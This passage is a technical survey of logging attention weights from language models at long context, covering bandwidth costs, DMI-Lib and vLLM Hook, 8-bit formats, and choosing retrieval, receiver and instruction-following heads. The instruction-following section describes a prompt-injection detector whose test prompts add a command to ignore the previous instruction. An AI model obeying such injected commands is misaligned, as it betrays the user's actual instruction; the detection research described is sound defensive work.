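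| Link | Nominal rate | Time for 295 MB |
|---|---|---|
| A100 GPU memory | 2,000 GB/s | 0.15 ms |
| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | 121 GB/s | 2.4 ms |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 63 GB/s | 4.7 ms |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | 31.5 GB/s | 9.4 ms |
| PCIe 5.0, 4 lanes (one solid-state drive) | 15.8 GB/s | 19 ms |
| 100-gigabit network | 12.5 GB/s | 24 ms |
| PCIe 4.0, 4 lanes (one solid-state drive) | 7.9 GB/s | 37 ms |

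GPUs usually have 16 PCIe lanes, so even the older PCIe 4.0 link of an A100 can carry the weights of one sequence. Writing them to disk is harder, because a single PCIe 5.0 drive would have to write at almost the full rate of its link for nearly three minutes. Most drives write more slowly than that, especially once their fast cache is full. If a drive sustains 7 GB/s, the unwritten data in host memory grows to about 1.2 TB by the end of the answer (arithmetic). Two or three fast drives sharing the writes would keep up.

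Sending out one step's weights takes about as long as reading the whole cache, 9.4 milliseconds, because the weights are 1/64 as large as the cache but the A100's PCIe link is only about 1/63 as fast as its memory. Stopping the model during each transfer lengthens the step from 17.5 to about 27 milliseconds and cuts the speed from 57 to 37 tokens a second. Running the transfer during the next step instead adds almost no time (arithmetic).

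Batched serving uses up this margin. The GPU reads the model's parameters once per step for the whole batch, so with a larger batch it spends more of its time reading caches and produces attention weights faster. With three sequences of the example's length, about as many as fit on an 80 GB A100, the rate reaches 24 GB/s. The upper limit is 1/64 of the memory bandwidth, or 31 GB/s on an A100, which is about the nominal rate of its link. Nvidia's newer B200 has roughly four times the memory bandwidth, which raises the limit to about 125 GB/s, but its PCIe 5.0 link has only twice the capacity and can carry half that rate. By calculation, a server with eight GPUs that each log one sequence at 50 tokens a second must store 118 GB/s in host memory and on disk.

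Recording prefill live is even harder. In the example, the prompt's triangle of weights comes to 16.6 TB, which would take almost nine minutes to move over PCIe 4.0. By a rough estimate, an A100 running at half its peak arithmetic rate would finish prefill in about 40 seconds. The transfer would take 13 times as long as the computation, so no scheduling could hide it.

### DMI-Lib

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, a tool that moves internal states off the GPU while the model keeps running. Such tools insert hooks, small pieces of code that copy out a value at a chosen point in the model. In PyTorch, the software in which most open models run, hooks call a Python function on the CPU. The call interrupts the GPU and prevents the use of CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that run without instructions from the CPU.

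A DMI-Lib hook is itself a GPU operation, so it can be part of such a graph. It copies the value into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the program refills from the start after reaching the end. It also writes a short record of the data's location. A CPU thread checks these records and, when enough data is waiting, copies a batch to pinned host memory, which the GPU can transfer to directly. A second thread moves the data to ordinary host memory. The tool then labels the data with its request and token positions and writes it to a database.

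To measure how much the ring buffer helps, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B on a batch of 64 sequences of 128 tokens, saving ordinary internal states. DMI-Lib slowed prefill by 1.36% and a decoding step by 5.05%. Without the ring buffer, it slowed them by 21.63% and 63.67%. Hugging Face's built-in extraction slowed prefill by 106.2% and decoding by 11.3%, because the model waited for each transfer.

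The main offline test of DMI-Lib used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on an H100, with 500 requests sampled from two collections of chatbot conversations. Prompts averaged 211 tokens and answers 549 in one collection, and 247 and 400 in the other. With seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead. PyTorch's own hooks added 34.0% to 59.8%, and NNsight, a library for inspecting models, added 54.1% to 71.2%. In an online test with vLLM, DMI-Lib increased the time per output token by less than 10% at up to 16 requests a second.

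These runs recorded queries, keys, values, hidden states and similar vectors, but not attention weights, which take much more space at long context. In Qwen3-8B, a token's hidden states take 295 KB across the 36 layers, whatever the token's position. Its attention weights grow with position. They take about six times as much space as the hidden states at position 750, roughly the length of the test conversations, and a thousand times as much at position 128,000 (arithmetic).

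The disk test is similarly undemanding. Yu and colleagues ran 640 requests through Qwen3-4B, each with 128 prompt tokens and 500 generated tokens, and saved the hidden states and logits. Writing these to a database on disk lengthened the run from 384.1 to 402.7 seconds (4.86%). At 2 bytes per number, the data works out to at most about 0.2 TB, or 0.5 GB/s. Logging the running example would require thirty times that rate.

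Only one of their speed tests included attention weights, and it covered only prefill, the phase that produces data fastest. The overhead was 12.9% to 31.6% with a small set of hooks and 574.9% to 725.9% with all 325, which included the weights from eager attention. With the full set, the run took about seven to eight times as long as without recording. The overhead with PyTorch's hooks was only slightly higher, at 807.0%, because the PCIe link was the bottleneck for both. The text does not give the model, GPU or sequence length for this test, so the result can't be scaled to a longer context.

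A larger ring buffer delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it. Yu and colleagues used a 2 GB buffer in a test of memory use. In the running example, a buffer of that size holds the weights of fewer than seven steps, or about 0.14 seconds of generation (arithmetic). A buffer can smooth out short bursts, but over a whole answer the link has to carry all the weights the model produces.

When the link cannot keep up, DMI-Lib can either pause the model or stop recording some of the requests in the batch. Dropping requests cut the overhead in DMI-Lib's test from 692.0% to 55.8%. This works for sampling many short conversations, but not for a single long document, because the only request to drop is the one the user wants to study. Users can also switch off hooks before a run, which reduces the data without losing whole requests.

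ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a later benchmark by the tool's developers, reports an overhead of 2.7% for DMI and 41.7% for vLLM's built-in feature. It covers prefill of Qwen3-4B on an A100 with 32 sequences in a batch, and excludes storage overhead. For each token, vLLM saved 37 hidden-state vectors of 2,560 numbers each, and DMI saved about 13 times as many numbers. At the reported 23,995 tokens a second, DMI's output works out to 59 GB/s, almost twice the nominal rate of the A100's PCIe link. The low overhead therefore probably comes from a short burst, or from a setup that did not send everything to the host, and a long run could not sustain it.

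This benchmark doesn't include attention weights either. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* points out that with a fused kernel, neither DMI nor vLLM's feature can capture them without a change to the kernel. Its example of capturing them uses eager attention in Qwen3-0.6B on a 17-token prompt. The complete tables for that prompt take about 260 KB (arithmetic).

Among the runs whose length Yu and colleagues state, the longest had 250 prompt tokens and 1,000 generated tokens, about a hundredth the length of the running example. It recorded hidden states and logits. Neither their paper nor ProjectDMX's comparisons include a measurement at 32,000 tokens or more. Other groups may have made one, but for now the long-context estimates are calculated from bandwidth.

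The software is also likely to change. ProjectDMX's *DMI*, the tool's public code page, calls it a research preview and lists support for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and models of the GPT-2 family. The developers plan to improve how it schedules PCIe traffic. Serving systems may use the same link to move KV caches between GPUs, host memory and disk, and a log of attention weights would compete with those transfers.

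### Number formats

Storing each weight in fewer bytes reduces both traffic and file size, but the weights at long context are so small that some common formats lose most of them. A row of 128,000 weights that sum to 1 has a mean weight of 1/128,000, or 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. In a head with a strong attention sink, most weights are below this mean. If the first token receives half of the total weight, the others average 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

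The usual 16-bit format, float16, stores numbers at full precision only down to 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. Below that, float16 rounds numbers to multiples of a fixed step, 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, so these "subnormal" numbers lose precision as they get smaller. The mean weight is about 131 steps, so rounding changes it by at most 0.4%. A weight of 10⁻⁶ is only 17 steps, so the error can reach 3%. Some GPU code saves time by treating subnormal numbers as zero, which loses every float16 weight below 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, including the mean.

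Bfloat16, Qwen3-8B's own format, uses more of its 16 bits for the exponent than float16 does. Its rounding error is at most 0.4% for weights down to about 10⁻³⁸, which makes it the safer choice for a log. Float16 is more precise for large weights, but if the model's software has already rounded the weights to bfloat16, converting them to float16 cannot recover the lost precision.

The simplest way to store each weight in one byte is linear quantization, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into 255 equal steps of 0.0039 and rounds each weight to the nearest step. Every weight below about 0.002 becomes zero. Since the weights in a row sum to 1, at most 510 of them can be above that threshold, so at least 99.6% of the entries in a row of 128,000 are stored as zeros. The lost weights can add up to a meaningful share of the row. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a passage of 10,000 tokens,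 with 5 × 10⁻⁶ on each, the passage receives 5% of the row's total weight, but all of its weights are stored as zeros.

Scaling each row by its largest weight helps when the row's weights are fairly even, but it does little for a row with a sink, because the sink's weight sets the scale. A program could store the first token's weight separately and scale the rest, but any other large weight in the row would cause the same problem.

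A logarithmic format stores the logarithm of the weight in equal steps, so the rounding error is the same percentage for large and small weights. For example, a program can reserve code 0 for weights below 2⁻²⁴ (6.0 × 10⁻⁸) and spread the codes from 1 to 255 over the range from there to 1:

code = 1 + round(254 · (24 + log₂ a) / 24)

The mean weight has log₂ a = −16.97, which gives code 75. That code decodes to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 3% too low, and no weight in the range is off by more than 3.3%. The errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel in the sum of a passage's weights. The second scoring pass can produce these codes without computing the weights first, because log₂ a = (s − LSE) / ln 2.

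The 8-bit floating-point formats that recent GPUs support, E4M3 and E5M2, are partly logarithmic, but their range is too narrow without scaling. E4M3 rounds weights below about 0.001 to zero, and E5M2 rounds the mean weight up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, almost double its true value. Multiplying the weights by 2¹⁵ before conversion brings nearly all of them into E5M2's normal range, but rounding error there can still reach 12.5%.

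| Format, without scaling | Weights it rounds to zero | What the mean weight becomes | Generated-rows record |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | below 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.29 TB |
| bfloat16 | practically none | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.29 TB |
| Linear, 8 bits | below 0.002 | 0 | 1.14 TB |
| E4M3, 8 bits | below 0.001 | 0 | 1.14 TB |
| E5M2, 8 bits | below 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.14 TB |
| Logarithmic, 8 bits | below 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.14 TB |

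For most logs, 3% precision is enough, since the weights are only a rough guide to what the model used. The logarithmic format then cuts the example's traffic from 14.7 to 7.4 GB/s, which a single fast drive can write.

### Compression

General-purpose compressors such as gzip or Zstandard shorten data that contains repetitions or uses some values much more often than others. They remove almost all the zeros from square tables, so a program that saves eager attention's tables unchanged can recover nearly half the space. The linear 8-bit record would also shrink to a small fraction of its size, but only because rounding has already discarded most of its content.

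Compressing the weights themselves saves less. In a bfloat16 weight, the sign bit is always zero and the eight exponent bits take only a few dozen likely values, but the remaining seven bits are close to random. If the weights of a row follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of four, the exponent carries about 3 bits of information and the full 16-bit number about 10. An ideal compressor would then reduce the generated-rows record from 2.29 to about 1.4 TB. Under the same assumption, the logarithmic codes carry about 6.5 bits of information in their 8 bits, so their record would shrink from 1.14 to about 0.9 TB. Real rows will differ from this curve, so compressing a few sample rows would give a better estimate for planning storage.

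Compressing the weights on the host also doesn't reduce traffic on the PCIe link, because they have already crossed it, and the compressor has to work as fast as the model produces them. A fast compressor handles roughly 0.5 GB/s per processor core, so the example's 14.7 GB/s would occupy about 30 cores. Converting the weights to 8-bit codes on the GPU takes very little time and reduces the data sent over every later link, so it makes sense to do that first and compress the files after generation has ended.

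## Recording only chosen heads and steps

An 8-bit format halves the generated-rows record, but recording only a few heads shrinks it far more. In the running example, 40 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads produce 40 × 992 million weights, which take 79 GB at 2 bytes each, compared with 2.29 TB for all the heads. The GPU then sends out at most 0.51 GB/s instead of 14.7 GB/s, which an ordinary solid-state drive can keep up with (arithmetic).

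People usually choose the heads once, on small tests, and then reuse the list:

1. Collect short examples in which it is clear beforehand what a useful head should attend to, such as a planted fact or the user's instruction.
2. Run the model on them, compute the rows of all heads, and score each head on how well its rows fit.
3. Fix a list, either of all heads above a threshold or of a set number from the top.
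4. On the long text, record only the listed heads, at every step, at every n-th step or at one decisive step.

Running eager attention and then keeping only 40 heads saves storage but no computation. The program also has to copy those heads' rows, because a slice of a PyTorch tensor shares memory with the whole tensor and keeps all of it on the GPU. Running a second scoring pass alongside the fused kernel takes less work, because it reads only the keys that the chosen heads use. Even if the 40 heads use 40 different key-value heads, the pass reads about 1.3 GB per step at the end of the example. The A100's calculated limit then falls from 57 to 55 tokens a second, compared with 45 for all heads.

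The table gives the size of several such records for the running example, at 2 bytes per weight (arithmetic).

| Heads | Rows recorded | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | all 8,000 generated tokens | 2.29 TB |
| 1,152 | every 29th generated token | 79 GB |
| 58 (5%) | all 8,000 generated tokens | 115 GB |
| 40 | all 8,000 generated tokens | 79 GB |
| 16 | all 8,000 generated tokens | 32 GB |
| 40 | every 10th generated token | 7.9 GB |
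| 40 | last prompt token only | 9.6 MB |
| 3 | last prompt token only | 0.7 MB |

Recording the prompt's rows as well would bring the 40-head record to 655 GB.

### Retrieval heads

For questions about a long document, the natural choice is the heads that copy text from the document into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, named these retrieval heads. They scored heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. A head copies a token if the model generates a token of the needle and the head's largest weight at that step falls on the same token inside the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g the set of tokens the head copies, then

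retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. For each generated token, the attention row to check is the previous token's.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They counted every head that scored above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed, and 45% to 73% scored zero. In Qwen3-8B, 3% to 6% of heads would be 35 to 69 heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a later paper on optimizing these heads, uses the same score and also averages it over a set of tests.

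The score needs only the position of the largest weight, which is one number per head and step. A program can therefore score heads on texts as long as the real ones and store almost nothing. The weakness is that the score counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that finds the right passage scores zero if the model paraphrases it.

A list of heads carries over well between models that share a base. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the head scores of a base model and its descendants, including a version of Llama-2-7B with its context extended to 80,000 tokens. The correlation was below 0.1 between model families, as expected, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and depends on the random start of training. A list for Qwen3-8B may work for a fine-tuned copy but not for a Llama model.

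Retrieval heads also affect tasks other than the test used to identify them. When Wu and colleagues masked these heads in Mistral-7B, its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on questions about recent news articles fell by 9.2% and 23.1% in two conditions. Masking other heads at random had no significant effect. Masking retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, but had little effect when the model answered directly from what it learned in training.

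### Receiver heads

A reasoning trace has no planted fact, so finding the heads that matter in it takes a different score. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for heads that keep returning to the same few sentences, and called them receiver heads. They used 20 traces on ten mathematics problems from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 1,920 heads. For each head, they averaged the weights between tokens into weights between sentences. They then took the mean weight that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. The head's score is the kurtosis of these means:

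kurtosis = mean of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴

Here x is the value for one sentence, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all sentences. The fourth power gives outliers most of the influence. If one sentence in 100 receives more weight than the other 99, which all receive the same, the kurtosis works out to 98. If half the sentences receive one weight and the other half a lower one, it is 1. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a single sentence with ten times the weight of the others gives the same kurtosis as one with 10% more. It is therefore worth checking how much weight a high-scoring head gives to the sentences that stand out.

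Computing this score requires complete rows of attention weights but no labelled examples. For one trace of average length (4,208 tokens), the weights across all heads take up a calculated 34 GB, so the program should average them layer by layer instead of saving them.

Bogdan and colleagues used the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, or 0.8% of the total, for most of their analyses. They used 32 in a case study and 64 for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the larger number gave clearer differences between types of sentence. The length of this list is therefore a matter of judgement, while the length of the retrieval list follows from a threshold with a plain meaning.

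The ranking is moderately stable. Heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45. When Bogdan and colleagues regenerated the trace without a given sentence, later sentences changed somewhat more if the top heads had given that sentence more weight (a rank correlation of 0.22). They warn that a sentence's position in the trace also affects its score.

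In both models, sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work received the most weight. The heads were mostly in late layers in the Qwen model, but the Llama model showed no such trend. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the kurtosis score to a third model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The method can be used on new models, but each model needs its own list of heads.

### Heads that follow the instruction

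To detect prompt injection, one can look for heads that attend to the user's instruction on clean input and turn away from it under attack. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, built a detector from such heads. For each head, they add up the weights that the last prompt token gives to the instruction. They do this for a set of normal prompts, N, and a set of attacked prompts, A, and compare the two:

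score = (μ_N − k·σ_N) − (μ_A + k·σ_A)

The list contains every head with a score above zero. A larger k requires a wider gap between attention on normal prompts and attention on attacked ones. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.50 of its attention on normal prompts and 0.20 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. The head is included at k = 2, where its score is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, but excluded at k = 4, where its score falls to 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

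Each example combines an instruction, "Say" and a random word, with one of 30 sentences written by GPT-4. An attacked version of each adds a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. Scoring takes one row of attention weights per head for each of these 60 short prompts, a few megabytes in total for a model of this size.

In Llama3-8B, k = 4 selected 0.3% of the heads, or about three. Hung and colleagues averaged these heads' attention to the instruction into a "focus score" and tested it on a public set of attacks. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random normal prompt scores higher than a random attacked one, was 0.986 with the selected heads and 0.821 with all heads. It was 0.985 with k = 3, which selected 2.1% of the heads, but dropped to 0.869 with k = 5, which selected 0.1%. For a log, recording slightly too many heads is safer than recording too few, since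 the longer list performs about as well and the extra heads take little space.

Hung and colleagues found that the same heads in Qwen2 showed the largest differences on their generated sentences and on two public datasets. With a separate list of heads for each model, the detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 on all five models they tried. However, their tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, have short inputs and a single turn. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests whether both the heads and the alarm threshold carry over to agents, which read web pages or files during a task. It also proposes replacing the single threshold with a trained linear classifier.

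### vLLM Hook

Hung and colleagues say their score adds almost no overhead, because the model computes the weights anyway. This doesn't hold with a fused kernel, which never writes the weights to memory. Ching-Yun Ko and Pin-Yu Chen, who co-wrote the paper, maintain vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in that exposes chosen internal values in vLLM.

Users of vLLM Hook list the layers and heads to record in a configuration file. The example in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 heads of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, all between layers 6 and 19. The model has 40 layers of 32 heads, so this is 3.2% of its heads, about ten times the share that Hung and colleagues selected in Llama3. Another setting, `last_token`, captures queries only for the last token of the prompt.

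The plug-in saves queries and keys rather than weights. A separate analyzer later multiplies them to get the weights of the listed heads. It then compares the attention on the instruction with the attention on the instruction and the user's data together, which excludes the weight on an attention sink elsewhere in the prompt. With a 120,000-token prompt, the keys used by these 41 heads take at least 0.95 GB, whereas a single row of weights per head would take 9.8 MB in total (calculated).

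Version 1, dated November 2026, reserves a fixed buffer for each layer, and vLLM's prerecorded CUDA graphs copy the queries and keys into it. Python hooks remain available but run only when the graphs are off. Ko and colleagues list two other uses of the captured queries and keys. One ranks documents by the attention they receive from selected heads. The other uses a single head, at the position where generation starts, to find the database columns that a question needs.

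For speed, the version 1 report says only that capture adds a small decoding overhead. The measured runtimes come from version 0. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, slides for a conference exhibition, timed Granite 3.1 8B with and without prompt-injection detection:

| Setup | Runtime | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without detection | 1.060 s | |
| vLLM Hook, version 0, with detection | 1.072 s | 1% |
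| vLLM plus a second model call that judges the prompt | 1.153 s | 9% |

In their tests of DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues measured far higher overhead for vLLM Hook. At one request a second, they report that the median time was 10 to 15 times the baseline for the first token and 5 to 8 times the baseline for each later token. They give first-token times of 152 to 252 ms with the plug-in and 12 to 34 ms without it. These ranges don't quite fit the stated ratio, because a model with a 34 ms baseline could take at most 7.4 times as long (252/34), but the slowdown is large either way. Yu and colleagues attribute it to hooks that made the model wait for each copy to the host and prevented the use of CUDA graphs.

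In their tests, Yu and colleagues copied the hidden states of all layers, while Ko and Chen ran a detector that needs only selected heads and one query position. Ko and Chen also timed the whole response, to which a short delay adds little. If the 12 ms delay they found all fell before the first token, it would double a first-token time of 12 ms. Version 1 removes the cause Yu and colleagues gave for the loss of CUDA graphs, but their figures don't measure its speed.

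Neither test shows the cost at long context. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's code page, reports that in version 0 the delay from capturing the last token's hidden state does not grow with the prompt. But computing the last token's attention weights requires the keys of every token before it, so capturing those weights should take longer as the prompt grows.

### Which steps to record

The detector needs only one row per head, on the assumption that the model commits to a response at the first generated token. This is reasonable when the answer is a label such as "spam". A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an instruction planted in the document could take effect at any of them. An agent starts a new response after every tool result, so the detector needs at least one row per head for each response.

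Recording every n-th step samples the whole output and takes 1/n of the storage. An event that lasts m steps, where m is smaller than n, has an m/n chance of including a recorded step. If the program records every 29th step, that chance is 10/29, or about 34%, when the model copies a ten-token sentence, and 1/29, or about 3%, for a decision that falls on a single token. Sampling is therefore a poor way to record retrieval heads, which are active in short bursts.

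Recording every n-th step suits receiver heads better. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 29 tokens, so recording every 29th step would give about one row per sentence. Because the receiver-head score averages over all later sentences, much of the noise in single rows should cancel. There seems to be no published measurement of how much information this method loses. A user can test it by recording every step of a few short answers, deleting all but every n-th row, and checking whether the same sentences still rank highest.

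A fixed recording interval can also match a repeating pattern in the output. If every line of a table has 29 tokens, recording every 29th step captures only one column. Recording one random step from each block of 29 avoids this and takes the same space.

A program can also choose steps by their content. The model computes a row before it chooses the token, so the program can hold the row on the GPU and save it only if the new token is part of a number or a quotation, for example. The rows for 40 heads take about 10 MB in total at the end of the example.

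### What a list can miss

Later analysis cannot recover the weights of unlisted heads from this record, which makes the record easy to misread. Wu and colleagues found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text. If all the listed heads attend to this token, known as the attention sink, the model may not have used the document, or unlisted heads may have retrieved information from it. If the answer is correct and the model could not have known it from training, unlisted heads retrieved it.

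Ablation can test a list of heads before anyone relies on it. The user sets the outputs of the listed heads to zero and measures how much worse the model does the task. As a control, the user does the same with an equal number of random heads from the same layers, because losing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. Wu and colleagues masked 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, and the needle test score of every model they tested fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage.

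The receiver heads did not clearly pass such a test. Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 16 times on each of 32 math problems. Its accuracy was 64.1% with all heads intact, and switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

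Only the difference at 512 heads, over a quarter of the model's heads, was clearly more than chance. A log of the top 16 heads can show which sentences these heads attend to most, but it can't support a claim that the model needed them to reach its answer.

If accuracy doesn't drop when the listed heads are ablated, those heads may never have mattered, or backup heads may have taken over. The user can check by scoring all heads again on the short examples with the listed ones off. Heads whose scores rise sharply are backups and belong on the list. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K that were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain words or contexts. With the strongest heads masked, the rest still retrieved part of the needle, such as the sandwich to eat but not the park to eat it in. A list of only the strongest heads would omit these weaker heads,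 and a list made with a single needle might too.

A list of heads chosen on short texts can also fail on longer ones. Rosser and colleagues found different receiver heads at different context lengths in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the heads became harder to identify as the context grew. They tested only this one small model and call for more research. In contrast, the retrieval heads of Llama-2-7B largely stayed the same after training on longer texts. To check a list, the user can score the heads at two lengths, compare the top of both rankings, and then ablate the heads from the short-text list on a long text. If the model still finds the needle at 120,000 tokens, it is using other heads. Qwen3-8B should have YaRN switched on during scoring.

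Ablation at this length takes a lot of compute if every run repeats prefill. Switching the heads off only during decoding lets all runs share one KV cache of the prompt. It also tests a generated-rows record more exactly, because it removes only what the heads do in the recorded rows. The same method can test whether the decision depended on skipped steps. The user switches the heads off at the recorded steps in one run and at the skipped steps in another, holding the earlier output fixed up to the token in question. If only the second run changes that token, the record leaves out the steps that mattered.

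Saving a little extra data guards against all of these failures. Saving the rows of all 1,152 heads at eight steps spread over the answer adds 2.3 GB to the 79 GB of the 40-head record (arithmetic). If an unlisted head puts a large weight on a relevant passage in those rows, the list needs revision. Saving the token IDs of the whole text takes another 0.5 MB and makes it possible to replay the text later with a longer list.

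## Keeping only the largest weights in each row

A top-k record saves the k largest weights in each row for every head, whereas a list of heads leaves out whole rows. With k = 64, the generated tokens' rows in the running example take 3.5 GB instead of 2.29 TB. The loss depends on how concentrated the weights in each row are, which varies widely between heads.

### The format and its size

For each row, the program saves

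- the positions of the k tokens with the largest weights,
- those k weights,
- the log-sum-exp of the whole row, and
- m, the sum of the k weights.

A position needs more than 2 bytes, because 2 bytes can only count up to 65,535. With 4 bytes for the position and 2 for the weight, an entry takes 6 bytes. The log-sum-exp and m take 4 bytes each, so the size is

top-k record = L · H · G · (6k + 8) bytes

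For k = 64, the entries take 3.5 GB and the two extra numbers take 74 MB (calculated). Using 3-byte positions and the 8-bit logarithmic codes described earlier would reduce each entry to 4 bytes and the total to 2.4 GB.

| k | Share of the last row's tokens | Generated rows | Prompt and generated rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01% | 0.9 GB | 14 GB |
| 64 | 0.05% | 3.5 GB | 57 GB |
| 256 | 0.2% | 14 GB | 226 GB |
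| 1,024 | 0.8% | 57 GB | 902 GB |
| 4,096 | 3.2% | 226 GB | 3.6 TB |

Each entry in the list takes three times as much space as a weight in a complete row, so the list only saves space if k is less than a third of the row's length. Above about k = 210, which is well below that limit, saving the queries and keys takes less space than the list. Recording only selected heads shrinks the record further. With 40 heads and k = 64, it takes 123 MB for the whole answer (arithmetic).

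Adding the row's log-sum-exp (LSE) to ln a recovers the raw score behind a saved weight a. The LSE also gives the exact weight of any unlisted token whose score is recomputed later. The program should calculate m, the sum of the saved weights, before rounding them, because rounding to bfloat16 can shift that sum by up to 0.4%. In a row with m = 0.998, that is twice the missing share of 0.2%.

### Finding the largest weights

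The program has to score every token in the row to find the largest weights, so a top-k record reduces storage and transfer but not scoring. During decoding, the second scoring pass slows the model as much as if the program saved every weight, but each step sends only 0.45 MB over the PCIe link instead of 295 MB. At 50 tokens a second, the top-k record takes about 23 MB/s, which any disk can write.

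The softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the program can select the largest raw scores and compute weights only for those. It can also process the keys in blocks, as *StreamIndex* does, so that it never holds the full row in memory.

Recording the prompt's rows takes much more computation. Scoring all pairs of prompt tokens again adds about 14 seconds to the roughly 40 seconds of prefill estimated earlier. That estimate excludes selecting the largest weights, which GPUs do less efficiently than multiplication.

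An approximate search can avoid scoring every token. Synk, Hoover and colleagues (*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, 2025) keep the prompt's keys in a database in host memory and use a nearest-neighbour search to find those with the largest dot products with the query. The search takes less than linear time, and they used it to generate text from a one-million-token prompt with about 16 GB of GPU memory. However, it can miss some of the largest weights, and it doesn't produce the log-sum-exp, which depends on every score in the row.

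If the model's own attention runs in a fused kernel that returns the log-sum-exp, a program can use that value to compute the exact weight of each token the search finds, and then their sum, m. When the remaining weight, 1 − m, is smaller than the smallest weight on the list, the search can't have missed any of the row's largest weights. In other rows, it may have missed some.

### How much of the head's output the list explains

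Dropping weights changes the weighted average of value vectors that a head outputs, and m limits the size of the change. Call the sum over the kept tokens o_kept. Then

o − o_kept = the sum of a_j v_j over the dropped tokens

The dropped weights add up to 1 − m. If V is the length of the longest value vector, the sum on the right can't be longer than (1 − m) · V, and it reaches that length only if all the dropped vectors have length V and point the same way.

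Some programs rescale the kept weights so that they sum to 1 again. The output is then r = o_kept / m. Write t for the average of the dropped values, weighted by their own weights. The true output is a mixture of the two:

o = m · r + (1 − m) · t

r − o = (1 − m) · (r − t)

Both r and t are averages of value vectors, so neither is longer than V, and their difference is at most 2V. The rescaled output is therefore off by at most 2(1 − m) · V. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) proves this bound, and *SampleAttention* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the first bound with a different measure of length. Using either bound requires logging V for each key-value head in each layer, which is 288 numbers for Qwen3-8B.

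The table applies the bounds to two invented rows of 128,000 weights, with k = 64.

| | Concentrated row | Diffuse row |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Other large weights | 0.035 on each of 10 tokens in one sentence | 0.00007 on each of 10,000 tokens in one chapter |
| m | 0.97 | 0.304 |
| Largest possible change, not rescaled | 0.03 V | 0.70 V |
| Largest possible change, rescaled | 0.06 V | 1.39 V |
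| Weights needed to reach 90% | 10 | about 8,600 |

In the concentrated row, the next 53 weights are assumed to add 0.02 in total. In the diffuse row, the list contains the first token and 63 of the chapter's 10,000 tokens, whose weights are only slightly larger than the rest. Rescaling the listed weights to sum to 1 would make this row seriously misleading, because the first token's weight would become 98.6% even though 70% of the head's attention goes to the chapter. A log should therefore store the weights without rescaling them.

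The attention sink also inflates m. A head that puts 0.95 on the first token has m above 0.95 even if the list misses nearly all the weight on other tokens. A better measure is the share of those other tokens' weight that the list holds, (m − a_1) / (1 − a_1), where a_1 is the first token's weight. This share is 93% for the concentrated row and 0.6% for the diffuse one.

These bounds describe the worst case. The dropped values may point in different directions and cancel, so a low m doesn't prove that the output would change much. Yang and Li point out that one vector is enough to determine the actual change. It is the sum of a_j v_j over the dropped tokens, and adding it to o_kept gives the exact output. A program can get this vector by subtracting o_kept from the head's output, which the fused kernel computes anyway. Saving it takes 256 bytes a row, or 2.4 GB for the generated rows (arithmetic).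 The vector shows the combined contribution of the dropped tokens, but not which tokens it came from.

Yang and Li tried replacing this vector with generic ones in Qwen3-8B, using 4,000-token texts and k = 64. Compared with no correction, the error was 1.41 times as large with a random vector of the same length and 1.39 times as large with the vector from another document.

### How concentrated rows are at long context

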